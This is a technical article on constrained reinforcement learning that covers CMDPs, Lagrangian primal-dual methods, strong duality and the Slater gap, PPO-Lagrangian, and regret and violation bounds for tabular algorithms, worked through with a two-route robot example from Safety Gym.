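# Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Tabular Theory to Lagrangian Agents on Safety Benchmarks

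## Constraints, multipliers and two ways to count violations

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some measured harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program (the agent) observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate on average. The usual motive is safety, since an agent that learns by trial and error will also try harmful actions. With a separate limit on harm, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of reward to deduct for a collision.

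### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, and a limit $d$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward over one episode (one run from start to finish) and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected total cost. The problem is then

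$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Theory papers often flip the sign and require a second reward to stay above a threshold. The logic is the same.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, around this model. In one task, a robot drives to a series of goals across a floor with hazards, which are circles it can drive through, and each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has two routes. If it drives straight through the hazard, it reaches 10 goals per episode and spends 50 steps inside the circle, for a cost of 50. If it drives around the hazard, it reaches 6 goals and incurs no cost. The cost limit is 25 per episode.

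If the robot goes through with probability $p$, then $J_r = 6 + 4p$ and $J_c = 50p$. The best value of $p$ that respects the limit is one half, which gives an average of 8 goals and an average cost of 25, exactly the limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses that in a CMDP the best policy may have to be random, as it does here.

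Subtracting a fixed penalty for each hazard step can't replace the limit, because no fixed penalty makes the coin flip the single best choice. With a penalty of 0.07 goals per step, going through is worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, which beats 6, so the robot always goes through. With a penalty of 0.09, going through is worth only 5.5, so the robot always goes around. Ray and colleagues argue that, in practice, no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts, so a designer who guesses too low gets an unsafe agent and one who guesses too high may get an agent that learns nothing.

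Critics object that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere, because someone still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues respond with the conjecture that a cost function should carry over between tasks better than a reward function does, because a rule like not striking people holds whatever the task.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective through a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier:

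$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Each unit of expected cost above the limit lowers the objective by the multiplier $\lambda$, and each unit below the limit raises it by $\lambda$. Since the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, maximising $L$ for a fixed $\lambda$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step. The main attraction of the approach is that any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem.

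What distinguishes a multiplier from a hand-picked penalty is that it moves. After each policy update, the algorithm compares the cost with the limit and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. A method that alternates between this step and an improvement of the policy is a primal-dual algorithm (the policy is the primal variable, the multiplier the dual one).

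In the two-route example, $L = 6 + 25\lambda + p\,(4 - 50\lambda)$. The term in parentheses changes sign at $\lambda = 0.08$, because 4 extra goals for 50 hazard steps is 0.08 goals per step. The best achievable reward also rises by 0.08, from 8 to 8.08, when the limit $d$ is raised from 25 to 26.

The pair $p = 1/2$, $\lambda = 0.08$ is a saddle point. A saddle point $(\pi^*, \lambda^*)$ satisfies

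$$L(\pi, \lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*, \lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*, \lambda) \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } \lambda \ge 0,$$

so no other policy does better at that price, and no other price makes $L$ smaller for that policy. Ding, Wei and colleagues treat the search for such a point as a game between one player who chooses the policy to push $L$ up and another who chooses the multiplier to push it down.

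### Strong duality and the Slater gap

It is not obvious that the game and the original problem have the same answer. For each price, let $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. This number is never below the best reward available within the limit, because for a policy that respects the limit the second term of $L$ can only add. The lowest value of $g$ over all prices is therefore the tightest upper bound that prices can give. Strong duality means that the bound is exact:

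$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \, L(\pi, \lambda) \;=\; \max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) \le d} \, J_r(\pi).$$

For the robot, $g(\lambda)$ is $10 - 25\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 0.08$ and $6 + 25\lambda$ beyond it. Its minimum is 8, the value of the coin flip.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that strong duality holds for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit. The textbook theorems don't apply directly because they assume concavity, and expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. The proof instead describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often each state-action pair comes up. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure, and any weighted average of two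 occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. So for any two policies, there is a policy that achieves the weighted average of their rewards at the same weighted average of their costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough for strong duality when some policy is strictly below the limit.

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* illustrates the multiplier geometrically for general problems with one constraint. If every policy is plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the multiplier is the slope of a straight line that touches the edge of the set of points. For the robot, the set is a line segment from (0, 6) to (50, 10), with slope 0.08.

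The room to spare has a name and a formula. The Slater gap is the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest available policy:

$$\xi = d - \min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

The robot can go around at no cost, so its gap is 25. The gap matters because it caps the price. At the optimal multiplier no policy can beat the saddle-point value, and that includes the safest policy $\bar\pi$, for which $L(\bar\pi, \lambda^*) = J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \xi$. Rearranging gives

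$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is (8 − 6)/25 = 0.08, which is exact. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, the numerator is at most $H$, so $\lambda^* \le H/\xi$. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to keep the multiplier inside a fixed range. As the cost limit approaches the cost of the safest policy, the gap $\xi$ shrinks towards zero and $H/\xi$ grows too large to be a useful bound on the multiplier.

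Strong duality determines the best value but does not provide a policy that achieves it. At $\lambda = 0.08$ the robot's objective is 8 for every $p$, so a solver that maximises it may return either the coin flip or "always through". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is not specific to the numbers in our example. In its monitoring problem, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third one. Choosing between its two permitted moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns that policy. With equal weights, for instance, every region gives the same reward, so all policies score the same.

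Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that if the multiplier keeps updating forever and the agent always follows an optimal policy for its current value, the long-run averages satisfy every constraint and the reward comes within a margin proportional to the step size $\eta$ of the optimum. But this guarantee covers only the run as a whole, and the policy at any particular moment may be far from the constrained optimum.

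### From a table to a neural network

Everything so far is easiest to analyse in the tabular case, where there are few enough states and actions to store a separate entry for each pair. A Safety Gym robot has continuous sensor readings and motor commands, so it cannot use a table. Instead, a neural network with weights $\theta$ maps each observation to a distribution over actions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks.

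In principle, some of the theory carries over to neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error $\epsilon$ at every state, the loss in the dual value is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma < 1$ is the per-step discount factor in their version of the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that multiplies the error by 100. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm always gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multiplier.

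They tested both points on a small grid with a safe bridge and an unsafe one, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path solver found the best policy for each multiplier value, the duality gap was effectively zero. When they replaced the solver with a single approximate learning step, the gap shrank more slowly and, as their theorem predicts, only to a neighbourhood of zero. When they forced the agent to treat each large block of the grid as a single state, it could fail to learn the task.

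They acknowledge that networks in common use mostly output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution, and so cannot imitate every policy. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot split a steering decision evenly between two separate directions, which the coin flip at the fork requires.

Training the network requires a way to improve $\theta$ from experience. The policy gradient is an estimate of the direction in which to change the weights so that expected reward rises:

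$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\bigr].$$

The first factor points towards weights that make the chosen action more likely. The second is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better that action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected future reward before choosing an action. The update therefore makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely.

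At the fork, the expected reward under the coin-flip policy is 8, so going through has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +25. With a multiplier of 0.08, the two cancel (2 − 0.08 × 25 = 0) and the gradient is zero. With a multiplier of 0.07, the gradient increases the probability of going through.

$V$ is not known exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. Constrained agents usually also have a cost critic, which predicts future cost. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe a trade-off between noise and bias in estimating the advantage. Estimates based on the rewards that actually followed an action are noisy, because later actions and luck also affect those rewards. Replacing some of those rewards with the critic's prediction reduces the noise but introduces bias from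 the critic's errors. They consider the bias more dangerous, because more data does not remove it and the algorithm can settle on a poor policy.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is the policy-gradient method behind many of the neural agents in this field. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates an advantage for each step, and then makes several passes of gradient ascent over the same batch. Reusing data like this is economical but risky, since the policy can drift far from the one that collected the data. PPO limits the drift through the ratio $w_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and the clipped objective

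$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Bigl[\min\bigl(w_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the clipping range, typically 0.2. With that value, the objective stops rising once an action with a positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as likely as before, or once an action with a negative advantage falls to 0.8 times its old probability. The minimum leaves changes in the wrong direction unclipped, so if an action with a negative advantage becomes 1.5 times as likely, the objective includes the full loss.

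Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other limit on policy updates. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which explicitly caps how far one update may move the policy.

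PPO-Lagrangian is, in outline, PPO applied to the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, with the multiplier $\lambda$ updated during training. PPO's clipping restrains how fast the policy changes, but it doesn't keep the cost under the limit.

### Signed and positive-part violation

While the multiplier searches for the right price, the agent is already acting, and some of its policies will break the limit. There are two ways to add up the damage over $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$:

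$$\text{signed violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr), \qquad \text{positive-part violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

The signed sum lets an episode below the limit offset one above it, whereas the positive-part sum adds only the excesses, so nothing offsets them. Theory papers call the first weak regret and the second strong regret, and prove bounds on both.

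The two-route robot shows how far apart they can be. Start the multiplier at 0.1 with a step size of 0.004, and let the robot always take the better route for the current price. At 0.1 going around is better, so the cost is 0 and the price falls by 0.004 × 25 to zero. At zero going through is better, so the cost is 50 and the price climbs back to 0.1. Six episodes look like this:

| Episode | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Excess over limit |
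|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | +25 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | +25 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | +25 | 25 |
| Sum | 150 | 0 | 75 |

The signed violation is 0 and the positive-part violation is 75. After 1,000 episodes of the same pattern, they would be 0 and 12,500. The robot reaches 2 fewer goals than the best allowed value of 8 in each safe episode and 2 more in each unsafe one, so its total reward loss is also zero. Both signed measures are zero even though the robot breaks the limit in every second episode. Cost rate, which Safety Gym uses to measure safety during training, also averages over safe and unsafe episodes, so they can offset each other.

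Efroni and colleagues call this effect error cancellation. They point out that a bound on the positive-part sum also bounds the signed sum, which is never larger, but a bound on the signed sum does not limit how large the individual excesses are. By contrast, if the positive-part sum is at most $B$, then at most $B/10$ episodes can have used a policy whose expected cost was more than 10 over the limit.

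The right measure depends on whether one episode can compensate for harm in another. It often can for quantities like energy use or wear, so the signed sum is a fair measure of them. Physical harm usually cannot be offset this way. Müller and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that hits a wall, where driving with excessive caution in the next episode does not make up for the crash.

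### A limit on an average

Even the stricter measure uses expected cost, which is an average over the possible random outcomes of an episode. Suppose the robot runs the coin-flip policy for six episodes and the coin happens to alternate sides. The robot incurs costs of 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 and 50, the same as in the table. But its policy had an expected cost of 25 every time, so both the signed and the positive-part violation are zero. A log with one cost per episode would look the same for this robot as for the one whose policy alternated between the two extremes, so experimenters have to average over many episodes of the same policy to see the difference.

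The constraint $J_c \le 25$ guarantees little about any single episode. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,400 in the remaining one satisfies it, with an average of 24. Because costs are never negative, the constraint does put a weak bound on the tail, since at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more.

Designers who need more can use a different constraint, and Ray and colleagues mention several from earlier work. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches some level. A constraint on the conditional value at risk limits the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. A per-state constraint applies the limit separately in every state.

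Each of these lowers reward. If going through the hazard incurs a cost of 50 and the robot may do so in at most 5% of its episodes, its average falls from 8 goals to 6.2. Safety Gym's experiments constrain only the expected cost, so an agent that satisfies the constraint may still have individual episodes far above the limit.

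## The tabular primal-dual algorithm and its regret and violation bounds, 2020

In the two-route robot example, the outcome of each route was known in advance. An agent without such knowledge has to estimate rewards, costs and transitions from experience while it searches for the right multiplier. Efroni and colleagues analysed four tabular algorithms that do both, with proofs but no experiments. OptPrimalDual-CMDP is the closest of the four to the neural agents used in practice. In each episode, it takes one small step on the policy and one on the multiplier.

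The agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, always from the same starting state, in a CMDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each step's reward and cost are random numbers between 0 and 1. A policy may use different action probabilities at different steps, so its table has $SAH$ entries. Efroni and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which is equivalent. They allow several constraints with a multiplier for each, but one constraint is enough to follow the argument.

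### One episode

At the start of an episode, let $n$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The agent's reward and cost estimates, $\bar r$ and $\bar c$, are averages over these $n$ visits. Its estimate $\bar p(s')$ of the probability of moving to state $s'$ is the fraction of these visits that led to $s'$.

The agent then shifts these averages in its own favour by a bonus $b$:

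$$\tilde r = \bar r + b, \qquad \tilde c = \bar c - b, \qquad b \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{n}} \;+\; H \sum_{s'} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\bar p(s')\,(1-\bar p(s'))\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{\ell}{n} \right).$$

Here $\ell$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem, and the formula omits constant factors. The first term of $b$ covers the error in the average reward or cost. The sum covers the error in the transition probabilities, multiplied by $H$ because the future reward or cost from any state is at most $H$. All these margins hold in all $K$ episodes with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer picks $\delta$. The estimated reward of any policy is then at least its true reward, and its estimated cost is at most its true cost.

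This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, an established principle in reinforcement learning. An action the agent has rarely tried looks better than it probably is, so the agent tries it, and either the action is good or its count rises and its bonus shrinks. In a CMDP, optimism about cost also keeps the estimated cost of the best policy $\pi^*$ within the limit throughout learning. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) describes an earlier method that planned with the plain averages. With that method, the estimated problem could have no policy within the limit for arbitrarily long stretches, which left the agent without a plan to follow.

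The agent also has to include the limit in its planning. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states, in which each step in state 2 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and steps in state 1 bring neither. One action leads from state 1 to state 2 with an unknown probability $\theta$ above one half. In every other case, the agent is equally likely to move to either state. An optimistic agent that ignores cost learns to choose that action in state 1 and spends a fraction $2\theta/(1+2\theta)$ of its time in state 2. At $\theta = 0.75$ this fraction is 60%, so the agent's average cost stays above a limit of 0.55 however long it learns.

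Optimism fits awkwardly with a safety constraint because the agent assumes an untried action is harmless and has to cause some harm to learn otherwise. The violation bound limits the total harm but does not prevent the agent from causing some. Efroni and colleagues contrast their approach with conservative exploration, which only allows policies that do about as well as a known baseline. They consider conservative exploration too cautious to perform well in practice. A version for CMDPs from the same year also requires known transition probabilities and a safe starting policy.

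Next, the agent evaluates its current policy $\pi_k$ in the estimated model by working backwards from the last step. For cost, the recursion is

$$\hat Q_{c,h}(s,a) = \max\Bigl\{0,\; \tilde c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{c,h+1}(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $\hat V_{c,h}(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q_{c,h}(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_k$. The recursion for reward has a ceiling at the number of steps left instead of a floor at zero. Without this truncation, large bonuses would add up over the steps to impossible values, such as a negative total cost.

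The bonuses are large even in a small problem. With 20 states, 4 actions, 50 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the constants in the proofs give a bonus above 10 to an entry that the agent has visited in every episode, although no step can cost more than 1. Every estimated cost is zero after truncation, the multiplier stays at zero, and every action looks equally good, so the agent acts at random for the whole run. The bonus drops below 1 only after more than 100,000 visits to the same entry. The theorem describes growth over very long runs and does not predict performance in a run of this length.

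After the evaluation, the agent updates its policy in every state and at every step by exponential weights:

$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, \exp\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[\hat Q_{r,h}(s,a) - \lambda_k\, \hat Q_{c,h}(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the estimated reward minus the current multiplier times the estimated cost. If the two-route robot chooses each route with probability 0.5, the multiplier is 0.07 and the estimates are exact, the bracket is 6.5 for going through and 6 for going around. With a step size $\beta$ of 0.1, the probability of going through rises from 0.5 to about 0.512.

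The prescribed step size is $\beta = \sqrt{2 \ln A / K}\,/\,(H(1+\Lambda))$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest value the algorithm allows for the multiplier. This step size makes learning slow. With 4 actions and 10,000 episodes, the odds between two actions change by at most 1.7% per episode.

The multiplier update uses the same evaluation:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\Bigl\{\Lambda,\; \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr\}\Bigr\}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\Lambda}{H\sqrt{K}}.$$

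It differs from the plain update in two ways. The cap $\Lambda$ keeps the values in the policy update bounded, and $\hat J_c(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost under the estimated model, whereas a simpler agent might use the cost it incurred in its last episode. Since the estimated cost is always within $H$ of the limit, the multiplier moves by at most $\Lambda/\sqrt{K}$ per episode. It therefore needs at least $\sqrt{K}$ episodes to rise from zero to the cap, or 100 episodes in a run of 10,000.

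Finally, the agent plays $\pi_k$, the policy it has just evaluated, for $H$ steps and adds its observations to its counts. The updated policy and multiplier take effect in the next episode.

### Why the sums grow as √K

The proof combines regret and signed violation in a single inequality. Write $v_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the excess over the limit in episode $k$, which is negative when the policy is safe. For every fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$,

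$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \;\le\; E_{\text{mult}} + E_{\text{policy}} + (1+\lambda)\,E_{\text{est}}.$$

The three terms on the right come from the multiplier updates, the policy updates and the estimation errors, and each grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

**The multiplier updates.** Let $\hat v_k$ be the estimated excess, and consider the distance between the current multiplier and the fixed $\lambda$. Cutting the multiplier off at 0 and $\Lambda$ can only bring it closer to a $\lambda$ inside that range, so

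$$(\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda)^2 \;\le\; (\lambda_k - \lambda)^2 + 2\eta\,\hat v_k\,(\lambda_k - \lambda) + \eta^2 \hat v_k^2.$$

Summed over all episodes, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. With the multiplier starting at zero, this leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\lambda - \lambda_k)\,\hat v_k \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat v_k^2 \;\le\; \Lambda H \sqrt{K}.$$

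The prescribed step size balances the two terms. A larger $\eta$ increases the second term because the multiplier fluctuates more, and a smaller one increases the first because the multiplier takes longer to approach its optimal value. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, both terms are of order $\sqrt{K}$.

**The policy updates.** The best policy $\pi^*$ respects the limit, so subtracting a penalty of $\lambda_k$ times its excess over the limit can't lower its value. It is therefore enough to compare the penalized values of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_k$ at the current $\lambda_k$. The value difference lemma splits the gap between the true penalized value of $\pi^*$ and the estimated penalized value of $\pi_k$ into two parts. The first part adds up, over the states that $\pi^*$ visits, how much better its choice of action is than that of $\pi_k$ according to the estimates. The second part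 collects the errors of the model. Optimism matters most here, because estimates that err in the agent's favour ensure that this part is never positive, so the proof can drop it.

That leaves the choices of action, and exponential weights have a guarantee for those. In any one state and step, the total shortfall against any fixed choice of action is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, K M^2,$$

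where $M$ is the range of the values. The guarantee holds for any sequence of values within that range, even one that changes from episode to episode. This matters because the priced values change whenever the multiplier does. With the cap in place, $M = H(1+\Lambda)$, and adding up the $H$ steps gives a total of $H^2(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{2K \ln A}$. Without a cap, a growing multiplier would make $M$ grow too. The argument also needs a table, since it treats each state at each step as a separate learning problem whose update leaves all the others alone.

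The algorithm uses estimated values, but regret and violation are defined by true ones. The error at an entry shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, and the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the first $m$ visits is at most $2\sqrt{m}$. For 10,000 visits, the sum is at most 200, compared with 10,000 if the error stayed at its initial size. The agent plays the same policy it evaluates, so in an episode where it relies on poorly known entries, it is likely to visit them.

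Summed over all entries, the errors are of order $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$, where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow a given state and action. Efroni and colleagues print this term as $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$, but combining their lemmas gives an extra factor of $\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. This factor does not change the growth with $K$. The averages converge only because the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are the same in every episode.

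### From one inequality to two bounds

For $\lambda = 0$, the violation term drops out of the inequality and the regret bound remains. Up to constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\bigr) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{SANH^4K} + (1+\Lambda)H^2\sqrt{K}.$$

Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound on the total loss and halves the bound on the average loss per episode. No policy can lose more than $H$ per episode, so the bound is uninformative until $K$ exceeds $SANH^2$. In the problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and two possible next states after each action, this threshold is 400,000 episodes, even before including constants and logarithms.

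Violation is harder to bound, because the regret sum can be negative. An agent that breaks the limit may earn more than $\pi^*$, and this surplus could hide a large violation on the left-hand side of the inequality. The saddle point solves the problem by limiting how much reward a violation can buy. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, no policy beats $\pi^*$, so $J_r(\pi_k) - J_r(\pi^*) \le \lambda^* v_k$ in every episode. Inserting this for $\lambda = \Lambda$ gives

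$$(\Lambda - \lambda^*) \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \;\lesssim\; (1+\Lambda)\sqrt{SANH^4K}.$$

If the cap $\Lambda$ is at least twice the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, dividing by $\Lambda - \lambda^*$ shows that the signed violation is at most of order $(1 + 1/\Lambda)\sqrt{SANH^4K}$.

Efroni and colleagues set the cap equal to the Slater gap's upper bound on the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Strictly speaking, this is too low, because their proof requires a cap of at least $2\lambda^*$ and the Slater bound only guarantees at least $\lambda^*$.

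The two-route robot shows why the factor of two matters. Its Slater bound is exact, so the cap used by Efroni and colleagues would be 0.08, the same as $\lambda^*$. Suppose the robot drives through the hazard in every episode. It earns 2 goals more than the best allowed policy and exceeds the limit by 25 each time, so the left-hand side of the inequality changes by −2 + 0.08 × 25 = 0 per episode, and the inequality permits this behaviour forever. Doubling the cap to 0.16 makes the left-hand side grow by 2 per episode, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{K}$, so the inequality rules the behaviour out. Efroni and colleagues remark that larger caps also lead to convergence guarantees.

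Formally, the bounds require only that a strictly safe policy exists, and the agent doesn't need to know it. But the algorithm uses the cap in both step sizes, so the designer must set its value, which in practice means knowing a lower bound on the Slater gap. When the cap is large, halving the gap doubles the cap and roughly doubles the second term of the regret bound.

The same argument explains why the bound covers only signed violation. Bounding the positive-part sum would require comparing against a $\lambda$ that equals $\Lambda$ in unsafe episodes and zero in safe ones, but the squared distances in the multiplier step cancel only because the comparison $\lambda$ stays fixed for the whole run. Efroni and colleagues think the weakness lies in this type of algorithm, not just in their proof. The alternating robot, which had a signed violation of zero, illustrates what can go wrong. The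 bounds do provide a guarantee for the mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ policies at random before each episode. Its expected reward and cost are the averages over the run, so its shortfall in reward and its excess over the limit are at most of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

### Linear programming, with no offsetting

In the same paper, OptCMDP achieves a $\sqrt{K}$ bound on positive-part violation. In every episode, it considers all CMDPs consistent with the data so far and finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost is within the limit. It has no multiplier to adjust over time.

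This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, as in the proof of strong duality. Because the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the program has one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state.

The proof is short. For the policy chosen in episode $k$,

$$J_c(\pi_k) - d \;=\; \underbrace{J_c(\pi_k) - \tilde J_c(\pi_k)}_{\text{estimation error, } \ge\, 0} \;+\; \underbrace{\tilde J_c(\pi_k) - d}_{\le\, 0},$$

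where $\tilde J_c$ is the optimistic cost. The last difference is at most zero because the program enforces the limit in every episode. The excess in each episode is therefore no larger than that episode's estimation error, which is never negative, so safe episodes have nothing to offset. The errors add up to the order of $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$ as before. The argument uses neither a multiplier nor a Slater gap, and only requires that some policy satisfies the constraint.

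Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that, with such a bound, only a fraction of order $1/(\epsilon\sqrt{K})$ of the policies can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more.

OptCMDP is computationally demanding because its linear program has 80,000 variables even for the problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. A variant called OptCMDP-bonus plans with the average transition probabilities and larger bonuses, which reduces the program to 4,000 variables. However, it has no simple way to truncate impossible values inside a linear program, and its bound is much looser. For the same problem, with two possible next states each time, the part of the bound that doesn't grow with $K$ is about 1.2 trillion, compared with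 about 10 million for OptCMDP. A fourth algorithm, OptDual-CMDP, keeps the multiplier but computes the best optimistic policy for the multiplier's current value in every episode.

| Algorithm | Computation in each episode | Violation in the bound | Strictly safe policy must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program, order $S^2AH$ variables | Positive-part | No |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program, order $SAH$ variables | Positive-part | No |
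| OptDual-CMDP | Best policy for the current multiplier | Signed | Yes |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluation of the current policy and one small update | Signed | Yes |

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues later showed that an algorithm with multipliers can also achieve a $\sqrt{K}$ bound on positive-part violation, but their algorithm requires the designer to provide a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its distance from the limit. The researchers consider this requirement realistic in many settings, such as a race car for which a slow but safe way of driving is known. The agent plays only the safe policy until its model is accurate enough. The number of episodes this takes is of order $SANH^4$ divided by the square of that distance, or more if the distance is large. For the same small problem and a distance of 10, it is tens of millions.

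### The assumptions behind the primal-dual bounds

All these results assume that the agent returns to the starting state after every $H$ steps. Singh and colleagues studied an agent that runs without resets and must keep its average cost per step under the limit. They argue that the agent can't control both reward and cost over long runs in this setting, so they assume that under any fixed policy it ends up circulating in a single set of states. Their bounds on regret and signed violation grow as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Like OptCMDP, their algorithm plans with optimistic estimates subject to the cost limit and doesn't require a strictly safe policy.

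The bounds for OptPrimalDual-CMDP rest on seven assumptions:

1. **Finite states and actions.** The agent stores separate counts and action probabilities for each state and step, and can update one entry without changing another.
2. **Optimistic exploration.** Bonuses make the estimated reward too high and the estimated cost too low until the agent has enough data.
3. **Accurate policy evaluation.** The agent computes the expected reward and cost of its current policy exactly within the estimated model, and the errors of the model shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
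4. **A known bound on the multiplier.** The designer supplies a cap of at least twice the optimal multiplier.
5. **A strictly safe policy.** Some policy keeps its expected cost below the limit with room to spare, which makes the optimal multiplier finite.
6. **A fixed environment.** Rewards, costs and transitions follow the same probabilities in every episode, and every episode begins in the same state.
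7. **One update per episode with prescribed step sizes.** The policy and the multiplier each move once per episode, with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance.

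## Oscillation in the tabular algorithm and a version that damps it, 2024

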